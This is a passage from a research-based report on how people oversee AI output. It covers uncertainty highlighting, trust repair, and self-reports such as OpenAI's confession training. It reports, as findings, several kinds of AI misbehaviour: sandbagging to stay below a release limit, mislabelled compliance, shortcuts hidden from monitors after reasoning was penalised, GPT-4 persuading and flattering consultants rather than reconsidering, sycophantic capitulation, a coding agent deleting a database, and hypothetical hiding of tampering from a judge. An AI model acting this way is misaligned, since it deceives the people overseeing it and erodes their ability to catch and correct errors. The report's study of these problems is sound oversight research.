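Villavicencio and colleagues tested their three versions on 192 Americans who had a university degree and no medical job. Each person answered eight hard medical questions using answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four right and four wrong. They could also follow links in the answers or search the web. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each version and 48 to a group that saw no marks.

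Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, against 67.4% without marks). Marks on steps left agreement unchanged but made people check less often. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. No version made people significantly more accurate. They got 65.7% of questions right without marks, 64.8% with marks on words, 64.6% with marks on steps and 61.7% with a mark on the whole answer.

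The size of the drop in link clicking is less certain than its direction. Elsewhere the paper reports that people shown marks on steps clicked links on about 12% of the AI's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which can't average to 32%.

Whether the extra agreement is good depends on which answers people agreed with. The published averages for right and wrong answers allow a rough calculation:

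| | No marks | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.0% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 88.1% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 47.2% | 56.3% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| Catch rate | 52.8% | 43.7% | 49.4% | 41.7% |
| False challenge rate | 18.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 11.9% |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Criterion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

People who saw doubtful words marked were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw no marks, but they were more likely to accept both. Designers who hoped the marks would make people more careful would want the opposite. Marking the whole answer seems even worse, since people caught fewer errors and also rejected more right answers.

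These differences could be due to chance, though. The researchers found no significant interaction between the kind of mark and whether the AI was right, so they couldn't show that any version changed how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. Each group made only 192 judgements of wrong answers, all on the same four errors. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference in catch rate would take more than three times as many judgements.

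The experiment also can't isolate the effect of finer marks, because each version used a different source of uncertainty and a different display. Villavicencio and colleagues reasonably defend this as realistic, but it means the word version may have failed because token probabilities are a poor guide to medical error. The researchers did not choose answers for which the uncertainty was informative.

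Accepting an AI's answers more readily can still improve people's decisions overall. If the AI had been right more than about 65% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those with marks on words would have made more correct decisions than those without, though they would still have caught fewer of its errors.

People who saw marks on steps searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right, so much of the checking they skipped may have been unnecessary. But some of them may also have relied on the diagram instead of checking. Twelve people in this group said they hadn't verified answers, compared with five who saw a mark on the whole answer and four who saw marks on words. One explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

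### Improbable words and likely mistakes

A low token probability means that the model could easily have written something else, but this often doesn't indicate an error. For example, a variable in a computer program can have many good names, so any one of them is improbable. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared marks on improbable tokens with marks on tokens that a programmer would probably want to change.

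Thirty programmers each did three short Python tasks, starting from faulty code by OpenAI's Codex. In one task the code had no marks, in another it had marks on improbable tokens, and in the third it had marks on likely edits. The researchers had found the likely edits by asking nine other programmers to repair the same code and marking whatever at least four out of six changed.

| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
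|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Marks on improbable tokens brought no benefit. They often fell on correct code, and one programmer ignored them because there seemed to be one every two or three lines. Programmers worked significantly faster with marks on tokens likely to be edited than with marks on improbable tokens. They also changed 64.7% of the tokens marked as likely to be edited, compared with 46.5% of the same tokens when nothing was marked. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

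This was close to a best case, because other people had already found the mistakes. A working product would have to predict edits from records of programmers' past changes, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that such records would leave out mistakes programmers habitually overlook.

Using token probabilities to highlight doubtful figures helped people in an experiment on AI search. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some people saw the AI's measurements in plain text. Others saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third group also saw the rest in green. On the third and hardest choice, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours.

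The follow-up questions recorded in the logs explain this result. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked the AI for a direct comparison on that choice. Only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question, and all 19 got the choice wrong. Of the 31 people who saw colours and asked for a direct comparison, 15 followed it up.

A car's cargo space has one correct value, so a model's uncertainty about it is a better sign of error than uncertainty about a variable name. The experiment's setup also favoured the marks. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first on the hard choice, so its errors mostly came up red and a second query usually gave the right answer. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

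Marks on sentences worked in similarly favourable conditions. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, planted false or unsupported statements in AI answers about a fictional company's documents. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had also written the material, then marked suspicious sentences. It flagged all 104 planted errors and only 19 of the 501 sound sentences. Twelve people used the answers and the documents to complete a quiz:

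| What people saw | Quiz accuracy | Documents opened per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% | – |
| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84.4% | – |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% | 12.3 |
| The same, with explanations | 86.9% | 9.1 |

All three kinds of mark helped, but adding explanations produced no further measurable gain. People still ranked the version with explanations most useful. They seem to have opened the documents less when they had explanations, perhaps because they felt someone else had already checked the answer, but the evidence for this is weak.

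Kamei and colleagues then put wrong labels on half of a further set of answers. Accuracy was 78.6% where the labels were wrong and 90.0% where they were right. The two halves contained different questions, so the comparison is rough, but wrong labels may cancel most of the benefit. Earlier research cited in *HoT* (2025) likewise found that good highlights saved time and effort, while poor ones made people less accurate.

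Accurate marks don't guarantee a large benefit in professional work. In Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues' *QE4PE* (2025), 42 professional translators corrected machine translations with four kinds of error highlighting. Whether the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed, and whether people or software had produced them made only a modest difference. Bo and colleagues, whose experiment included highlights on uncertain words, warn that methods like this can also lower people's opinion of the AI's accuracy and make them reject its advice in general. The marks on words in the medical experiment had the opposite effect, so the direction of the effect seems hard to predict without a test.

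### Do people treat unmarked text as safe?

The clearest evidence that marking the doubtful parts of an answer might make readers trust the rest more comes from research on fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Compared with a control group that saw no labels, these participants believed the labelled headlines somewhat less and the unlabelled headlines, including the false ones, somewhat more.

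In a second experiment, 1,568 people were asked which headlines they would consider sharing, and the warning label was a blunter "FALSE". The labels again made people more willing to share unlabeled headlines. When the researchers also put "TRUE" on some of the true headlines, the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed. Many people who saw only the "FALSE" labels said they thought the unlabeled headlines had been verified, but far fewer thought so when there were also "TRUE" labels.

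People can reasonably draw this inference. Pennycook and colleagues use a model of rational belief to show that someone who thinks fact-checkers examine some headlines, and usually judge them correctly, should trust an unlabelled headline a little more. She will trust it too much if she overestimates how many headlines they examine.

The same reasoning applies to an AI's answer. Suppose a summary contains 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and the reader assumes that the marks cover eight of the errors and nine sound statements. If she is right, two of the 83 unmarked statements are wrong, or about one in 40, and she can reasonably skim them. But if the marks cover only three of the errors and the same nine sound statements, seven of the 88 unmarked statements are wrong, or about one in 13, which is little better than the one in ten she would have faced with no marks.

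Alarms raise the same problem. People who study them distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is relaxing while it is silent. Reliance in this sense includes a familiar form of automation bias, overlooking a problem because an automated system didn't flag it. A missed engine fault will probably become obvious, so an operator can learn to watch the instruments again, but a wrong date in an AI summary may never be noticed.

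People may take the unmarked parts of an AI answer to be correct. Several programmers in the code experiment said they took a lack of highlights to mean that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Cabrera and colleagues' experiment with notes on an AI's weaknesses offers some behavioural evidence, since people tended to follow the AI more on items without a note. *SpanUQ* warns that readers may think somebody has checked the unhighlighted text, but it didn't test this on people.

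Nobody has yet shown that marking parts of an answer makes people miss more errors in the rest. The idea is an inference from research on headlines and alarms, and the code experiment gives it little support. In one task, the code lacked a special case, an omission that no highlight could mark. Three of the nine people who saw marks on likely edits fixed the marked error but missed the omission, as did three of the ten who saw marks on improbable tokens and two of the eleven who saw none. Those with marks on likely edits did submit the flawed code sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes in the other two groups.

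A rough calculation from the same experiment's published averages suggests that marking likely edits drew programmers' effort to the marked code without taking any away from the rest. Programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens alone when likely edits were marked, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when nothing was marked. The second figure includes the faulty tokens that the marks would have covered, so the difference is not evidence that programmers neglected the unmarked code. Without those tokens, the averages imply that programmers who saw no marks also left about 87% alone.

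The search and quiz experiments can't settle the question, because their marks covered nearly all of the errors. The quiz with wrong labels comes closer, but it didn't distinguish the harm caused by missing marks from the harm caused by misplaced ones. A proper test would compare how many unmarked errors people catch when other parts of the answer are marked and when nothing is marked. Until then, designers should take the risk seriously, because it is natural to infer that the unmarked parts are correct.

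### What to mark, and how finely

A mark should cover the smallest thing the reader can check on its own, such as a figure, a citation, a step in a calculation or one element of a pupil's exercise. A single word is usually too small, unless it is itself a checkable fact, as with the cars' measurements. A single score is too coarse for a long answer. Programmers who saw a mock-up with one percentage for an entire piece of code complained that they would still have to find the fault themselves.

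The system should mark claims that are likely to be wrong. In most text, token probabilities are a poor guide to which claims those are. Better methods are to compare each claim with a source document, where one exists, and to learn from past corrections, as long as someone also looks for errors that reviewers did not correct. For the AI grader, the school could record which elements teachers change and have a second marker check a sample of those they leave unchanged.

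Marks should be few and simple. Many of the programmers liked the idea of darker and lighter shading, but almost all disliked exact percentages, which they had no time to interpret. Several wanted to know why the AI was uncertain. The quiz results suggest giving them a short reason with the relevant passage from the source, so that they check the answer rather than just trust the explanation. Highlighting can also point to evidence. *HoT* reports that 63 students verified AI answers faster when highlights showed which facts from the question the answer had used.

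Omissions need a different display. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest margin notes beside the lines where something may be missing. A grader could list all five elements of the mark scheme and show an empty row for any it did not assess, so that the teacher doesn't have to notice a gap in continuous text.

### Keeping unmarked text under review

One remedy, suggested by the "TRUE" labels in the headline experiment, is to show three states instead of two. A grader could highlight doubtful elements, tick those it has matched against the mark scheme, and leave the rest plain. So that the teacher doesn't have to guess what a plain element means, a short key could read, "No one has checked the elements without a highlight or a tick. About one in 13 of them is wrong."

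The tick must mean that something was actually checked. In the car experiment, green meant only that the model had given the number a probability above 50%. This did no visible harm there, but in general it would make confident errors look verified, and marks based on uncertainty already miss those errors.

Unmarked elements need random checks, as confident marks do. The grader can mix a few unmarked elements in with the highlighted ones it asks the teacher to check, which keeps her in the habit of reading them. With the numbers from the summary example, 50 checks of unmarked elements would find about four errors if the marks cover three errors in ten, and about one if they cover eight in ten. Finding four would be a strong sign that she has been trusting the unmarked text too much, and the school should then correct the figure in the key and have her check more unmarked elements.

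## Getting AI systems to report their own errors truthfully

A self-report, such as an AI grader's note that it could not read the last line of an exercise, shows the teacher exactly what to fix. But she can rely on such reports only if the grader reports nearly every shortcut it takes and seldom reports one it didn't take. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model towards whatever scores well, so a model that admits to poor work may score worse than one that hides it.

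### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty. After its main answer, the model produces a second output, a *confession*, which training rewards for honesty alone. It works like this:

1. The model answers a request as usual, and a *reward model* (a second AI that scores outputs) rates the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
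2. A system message, which comes from the operator and not the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones. It says whether the answer followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the doubts all included.
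5. That score affects only the confession. A model that cheated and admits it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, and gets a further reward for the admission.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" to appear to comply, though the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not followed the instruction.

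A model could also try to trick the judge that scores its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honesty to pay better. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Cheating then earns more reward. Denying it afterwards might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can do better by showing exactly how it cheated, which is easy to verify. Honesty pays whenever:

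chance the judge accepts a true admission > chance the judge believes a false denial

OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge with its main answers, so the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. This is good evidence for the argument when the judge can easily check an admission, but weaker evidence for subtle failures that a judge would struggle to understand even with an explanation.

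### What the 4.4% measures

Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average across these tests, it misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time.

It would be easy to read this as meaning that the model hid 4.4% of its misbehaviour, but the figure is a share of all answers, including the good ones. The share of misbehaviour left unconfessed is:

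chance of misbehaving and not confessing ÷ chance of misbehaving

If the model misbehaved in half of its answers, leaving misbehaviour unconfessed in 4.4% of all answers would mean that it failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour. That share would rise to 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of its answers. An overseer needs to know this share to judge how many of the errors the reports would miss.

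*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article on the research, gives enough detail to work it out for one type of misbehaviour. Five of the 12 tests concerned *hallucination*, or stating made-up information as fact:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of these answers. Hallucinations it did not confess made up 2.9% of the answers, or about 7% of all its hallucinations. The four figures add up to only 95.3%. If the missing 4.7% were all unconfessed hallucinations, the unconfessed share of hallucinations would be about 16%.

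Results for other types of misbehaviour varied. The 12 tests also covered following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass the model's rules, and the impossible task of writing a program that takes essentially no time to run. The model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 tests but to less than half in the other. The average of 4.4% does not show this difference.

Confessions are also better at covering what a model did than why it did it. Barak and colleagues looked at *sandbagging*, which is deliberately doing badly on a test, in this case because scoring above a limit would stop the developers from releasing the model. After a newer round of confession training, the model seemed to confess to sandbagging less often. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Someone deciding whether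 to keep using the model would certainly need to know that reason, though someone who only wants to correct the test score might not.

### False confessions

In the hallucination tests, the model also confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the answers where it hadn't. These false confessions matter more in ordinary use, where hallucinations are rarer than in tests designed to provoke them. If an AI hallucinated in 20 of every 1,000 answers and confessed at the same rates as in these tests, it would admit to about 19 of the 20 hallucinations but also falsely confess to about 200 more. Fewer than one confession in ten would be true, and a busy reviewer would probably stop reading them.

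The rate could well be lower on ordinary tasks. OpenAI attributes most mistaken confessions to honest confusion, for example about ambiguous instructions. But a developer who reports only how many errors a model admits leaves out how often it admits to errors it didn't make, just as a catch rate is incomplete without a false challenge rate.

### Errors the model doesn't know it has made

A model can't report an error it hasn't detected. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's candour, but it limits how useful the confessions are to an overseer. If an AI grader misreads a pupil's unusual method and wrongly concludes that the pupil made a mistake, it will report that it followed the mark scheme.

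Self-reports are most useful for shortcuts and omissions, such as tests that a coding agent didn't run or pages that a grader skipped, because the model usually has a record of these in its own work. Factual mistakes are harder for it to report. In OpenAI's tests, the model admitted most of its hallucinations, so it often has some sign of them, but confessions will probably miss the same confident errors that hedges and highlights miss.

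### Did the training make the model more honest?

Other researchers have questioned whether confession training improved the model's honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. The OpenAI team checked missed confessions from before and after training and found no intentional omissions in either set. There may have been little dishonesty to remove, in which case the model mainly learned to write more thorough reports.

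The team accepts that this is possible. They reply that the tests used a different judge, with different instructions, so the model didn't improve only by learning to score well with the training judge. When the model had misbehaved, the newer training made it more likely to say outright that it had broken an instruction, where before it might have said only that it was unsure. They also argue that trying harder to find out the truth is close to being more honest. On today's tasks, the two are equally useful to an overseer. The distinction matters if a later model tries to hide something, because thoroughness wouldn't prevent that.

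Work at Anthropic also casts doubt on whether a separate channel for confessions is necessary. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer truthfully when asked about their own behaviour, and their average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test that differed from the training. Some of the tested models had previously been trained to lie. Setting aside a special section for honest statements worked no better than training the model to be honest in general. The OpenAI team thinks its own results are more encouraging and wants to try the method at a larger scale.

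### Could a model learn to hide what the judge would miss?

Another objection is that scoring may reward a model for hiding misbehaviour that is hard to detect and hard to explain. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement, and the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down. Keeping quiet then gets full marks 99.9% of the time, and confessing 95% of the time. The model would score highest by admitting a few small faults and leaving out the serious one.

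The OpenAI team proposes strengthening the judge by giving it more computing time than the model it is judging, and heavily penalising any confession that leaves out tampering. The penalty can deter omissions only if the judge sometimes catches them. The critic who raised the problem suggested a large bonus for the most serious true admission in each report. This might work when the judge has a reasonable chance of understanding the admission, which is probably true of blatant cheating but not of subtle underperformance.

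A more basic version of the objection is that a judge rewards the reports it believes, which are not always true. A model that reports what a human would conclude from reading its answer will score as well as one that reports truthfully, and better whenever the judge is wrong. One proposed remedy is to train on tasks with hidden opportunities to cheat that the developers already know about, so that they can reward admissions of cheating they could not otherwise have detected. Critics doubt that this honesty would carry over to other tasks if the model can recognise which tasks are traps. The question is unsettled, and it matters more for future systems than for an AI grader that skips a page.

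### What happened when training punished admissions

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often contains admissions that the answer leaves out. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised such admissions because a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

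Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start (11 of them silent) became 126 by the end (46 of them silent). Anyone monitoring the model by counting words associated with cheating would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

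In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but this was one small run and not part of training any released model. Google cites the incident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Punishing admissions reduces admissions more reliably than it reduces errors. People also tend to report fewer mistakes when they expect blame. Confession training is meant to avoid this problem by rewarding honest admissions separately from good answers, but an organisation could easily bring the penalty back by accident. A school that tries three AI graders and buys the one that admits the fewest errors may have picked the one that leaves the most unreported. A developer who trains on user ratings could also penalise admissions if users give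 lower ratings to answers that come with a list of faults. Both examples are inferences from Google's result and lack the same direct evidence.

### A model that argues back

An overseer who doubts an answer will often just ask the AI about it. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study in which this went badly. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's suggestions, and classified its replies. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include people who never challenged the model.)

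When the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it first produced more statistics and information to support it. If they pressed it, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the recommendation. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them. Sometimes it admitted an error and called it minor, or said the consultant had failed to supply the data.

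GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently. A model should also defend its correct answers, so the number of defences doesn't show how much harm they did. Still, the study illustrates how a model can apologise without changing anything, and such an admission is of very little use to an overseer. Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers instead of confident narratives, and having a separate AI criticise the output.

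### A model that gives in

Models also have the opposite fault of giving up their answers too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often models abandoned an answer when a user disputed it. They gave way to a full counterargument 56.1% of the time on average, but to a casual challenge called the "Sure Rebuttal" 84.5% of the time. These rates don't separate justified changes from unjustified ones, but a good reason should be more persuasive than a casual remark. Models were also significantly more likely to side with a counterargument when a user raised it in conversation than when they judged it against the original answer.

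*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested older models against different persuasive tactics. On yes-or-no factual questions, GPT-4o mini's robustness score was 83.0 in the baseline condition and 79.0 when the message was polite. It fell to 40.1 when the message appealed to authority and 26.2 when it appealed to the model's self-esteem. Flattery has no bearing on whether an answer is right, so a model that yields to it will abandon correct answers as well as wrong ones. Llama-70B was less robust, scoring between 16 and 29 on the same questions whatever the tactic.

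These results don't necessarily contradict the consulting study. A model can replace a short factual answer with another, while an investment recommendation comes with pages of supporting argument. The consultants often asked for justification, which invites a defence, whereas the model in the tests was told that it was wrong. And GPT-4 did appear to give in to the consultants, telling them that they were correct while repeating its advice.

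### Why an admission under pressure is weak evidence

An admission is evidence of an error only to the extent that the AI is likelier to make it when it is wrong than when it is right. In terms of odds:

odds of an error after the admission = odds before × (chance of admitting when wrong ÷ chance of admitting when right)

Suppose an AI grader gets one mark in five wrong. When a teacher objects to a mark, the grader backs down 90% of the time if the mark is wrong and 60% of the time if it is right. After it backs down, the chance that the mark was wrong is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%, compared with 20% before she objected. If it backed down equally often in both cases, the chance would stay at 20%.

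If the grader instead confesses without being challenged, at the rates in OpenAI's hallucination tests, the chance that a mark is wrong after a confession is about 53%. Even with all the false confessions, this is much better evidence of an error than a confession made after a challenge, because the grader had no objection to agree with.

The teacher may still have an excellent reason for objecting. If she has seen that the pupil's method works, the mark is wrong regardless of the grader's response. The grader's agreement adds little evidence, and so does its disagreement if it defends every mark. She would learn more by giving it the exercise again in a new conversation, without mentioning the first mark or her suspicion, or by asking which line lost the points and reading that line herself.

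The same caution applies to the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. It admitted the error only when someone asked it to explain the deletion, which was already obvious.

### Do self-reports help the people who read them?

The confession results measure whether a report is accurate, but they don't show whether a person who reads it catches more errors. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to another AI that was monitoring the model. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though in some cases confessions improved its performance. Several of those tests were poorly suited to confessions because they measured whether a hint had influenced the model, not whether the model had done anything wrong. A human reviewer might also react differently than the AI monitor did.

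In the earlier examples of how people respond to flags, flags had to cover between a third and a half of all errors to be worth having. A model that admits 93% of its hallucinations is far above that range. On the test where it admitted less than half of its misbehaviour, its reports could do harm if people relied on them.

The format of the confession could add to this risk. In OpenAI's version, the model goes through its instructions and ticks each one it thinks it followed, with a reason. A reviewer may take the ticks as proof that someone has checked the work, when they are only the model's own assessment. It would be safer to show the admitted failures and doubts first, and to label the rest "the AI believes it followed these instructions; nobody has checked".

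### Checking self-reports against planted errors

Inserting errors after the model has answered tests self-reports no better than it tests flags. Planting a problem in the task works better, because the model then has to either report it or cover it up.

A school could take 300 exercises that already have reliable marks, blur the last line of the pupil's answer in 60 of them, and remove a diagram that the mark scheme refers to from another 60. The other 180 would stay unchanged. The grader would then mark all 300 and write a self-report on each one in response to the same neutral request.

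| Exercises | What an honest report contains | What the school measures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with a blurred line | The grader could not read the line | Share of unreadable lines it doesn't report |
| 60 with a missing diagram | The grader could not check that element | Share of missing diagrams it doesn't report |
| 180 unchanged, wrongly marked | The mark may be wrong, and why | Share of ordinary errors it doesn't report |
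| 180 unchanged, correctly marked | No error | Share of right marks with a false confession |

The school should keep these four figures separate, because the grader may report every blurred line but hardly any of its ordinary marking errors, and an average would hide this. Even if the grader reports all 60 blurred lines, it could still be missing up to about 5% of such problems, because a grader with that failure rate would report 60 in a row about one time in 20.

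The school should make the planted problems resemble those in real work and mix them in with ordinary exercises, so that the grader is less likely to recognise a test. It should also repeat the test when the model changes, since a new version may have learned to report less.

The school can then test whether the self-reports help teachers by randomly assigning teachers to see the same marks with or without them. It should compare how many right marks each group changes and how many wrong marks each group corrects, counting the errors that the grader reported separately from those it didn't. The unreported errors matter most. If teachers who see the reports catch fewer of these errors than teachers who don't, they are assuming that an exercise is marked correctly when the grader reports no problems, and the school should have them re-mark a random sample of those exercises.

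## Apologies and corrections after an error

When a school finds that its AI grader has given a wrong mark, it may want the grader's next message to encourage teachers to keep using the grader and to watch for more wrong marks. *Trust repair* is what a person or machine does to win back trust after an error, such as apologising, explaining or correcting. Researchers tend to judge a trust repair message by whether trust returns, but anyone who oversees the grader also needs to know whether it deserves that trust.

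The two aims can conflict. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who learned why an automated aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. One plausible reason is that an explained mistake looks like an exception. A teacher who hears that the AI grader misread smudged handwriting may conclude that it grades everything else correctly, though the explanation gives her no reason to think so.

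Those experiments are now more than twenty years old, but a newer one with conversational AI had a similar result. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people used AI agents that simulated a failure and then responded either in a human-like way or with an explanation. Both responses restored trust about equally well, but people who got explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the agent. The experiment measured trust and continued use, but not how closely people watched the agent. Whether continued use is good depends on whether the agent now works or is about to fail in the same way.

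### Weight of advice

Many experiments measure reliance by how far people move towards the advice they get. This is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*谁更听信AI?* ("Who is readier to believe AI?"), a Chinese study of personality and advice-taking, measured how much weight people gave to advice in tasks like guessing from a photograph how heavy a man is. If someone guesses 60 kg, an AI says 80 kg, and she settles on 70 kg, she has moved halfway towards the AI's answer, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its answer.

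The formula leaves out the man's real weight. If he weighs 62 kg, she should have stayed close to her first guess, and if he weighs 80 kg, she should have moved all the way to the AI's estimate. Her weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, so it measures how much people rely on an AI but not whether they rely on it at the right times.

An average can hide the difference that matters most to an overseer, between the weight people give an AI's right answers and the weight they give its wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right about eight photographs in ten. After one kind of apology, people give all its advice a weight of 0.6. After another, they give its right answers 0.7 and its wrong answers 0.2. The average is 0.6 for both apologies, but only the second has made people better at resisting bad advice. Researchers could easily report the weights for right and wrong answers separately.

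### When an AI apologises for bad advice

Two experiments published in *AI & Society* compared apologies from an AI and from a human expert. According to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, OwnYourAI's commercial summary of the paper, participants either estimated weights, which have a correct answer, or scored people's attractiveness, which is a matter of opinion. The adviser gave several accurate estimates and then made a large error. It then did nothing, apologised, or apologised and gave a cause. The researchers measured weight of advice (how much the advice influenced participants' answers) and confidence in the advice, so the experiments tested whether apologies restored trust.

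People forgave the AI less than the human expert. After the error and an apology, the average weight of advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human, according to the summary. If someone's estimate was 20 kg from the advice and they had been moving 14 kg towards it, a fall of 0.45 would reduce that to 5 kg, and a fall of 0.34 to about 7 kg. Confidence did not differ in the same way, which is another reason not to use people's feelings about advice to measure how much they follow it.

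The apology probably didn't cause the steeper fall for the AI, because an older experiment found a similar gap after faulty advice alone. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans* describes how 160 American students forecast the use of hospital rooms with help from a computer or a human specialist. After bad advice, the share of students consulting the computer fell from 70% to less than 45%, while the share consulting the human specialist fell by only about 5%. The students had reported trusting both equally at the start.

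A simple "sorry" from the AI did not significantly restore reliance in the *AI & Society* experiments. Giving a cause for the error helped, but only with the weight estimates. Of the two causes tested, blaming something outside the AI ("information fed into AI did not include similar images") worked better than admitting a limitation of the tool, such as not yet supporting certain features of the image.

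Both explanations give a useful warning that the AI is bad at images like this one. A careful user should rely on it less for similar images and about as much as before for the rest. Average reliance recovered in the experiments, but that doesn't show whether people made this distinction.

### Who should take the blame?

Researchers have done a good deal of work on whether an AI should blame itself or its circumstances, with mixed findings, as Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) concluded from their review, *AI Apology*. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people thought AI agents were more intelligent and likeable when they sincerely accepted blame than when they shifted it to others. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* reports an investment game with 193 people, in which a human-like agent regained more trust by blaming itself, while a machine-like one regained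 more by blaming outside factors. Chen, Luo and Yin, in *Trust repair after failures in online health consultation services*, tested 512 people and likewise found that the best apology from an AI doctor depends on how human it seems.

These studies measured people's impressions, trust and intentions. An overseer should care more about whether the stated cause is true, because a false explanation can do more harm than silence. If the AI grader misread a pupil's method but blames a blurred scan, the teacher will recheck the exercises with blurred scans and leave alone those that use the same method, whose grades are the most likely to be wrong.

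According to OwnYourAI's summary, the researchers think it could be acceptable in some settings for an AI to blame outside factors for its own errors, for example to keep users of a navigation aid calm in a dangerous situation. That may be right if panic is the greater danger, but as a general policy it would deprive people of the information they need to find the next error.

Users prefer different apologies for different errors, so asking them which they like best doesn't settle the matter either. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, then chose between pairs of apologies that were rote (a plain "I'm sorry"), empathic or explanatory. They generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy when the chatbot had made a sexist assumption about the user's career, and had no clear preference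 when it had invented a citation.

The study measured only which apologies readers preferred. In every conversation, Alice had already spotted the error and the chatbot then fixed it, so readers had nothing left to check. Checking matters most for the invented citation, since a chatbot that has made up one reference may well have made up others. Readers choosing the apology they like best have no particular reason to consider that.

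### A chatbot that corrects itself

Unlike an apology alone, a correction gives people the right answer. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether the source of a correction matters. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and shared its supposed tastes in food. Drew then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, people received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage.

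The researchers measured how much people's belief in the false claim fell and how they rated Drew afterwards, each on a seven-point scale:

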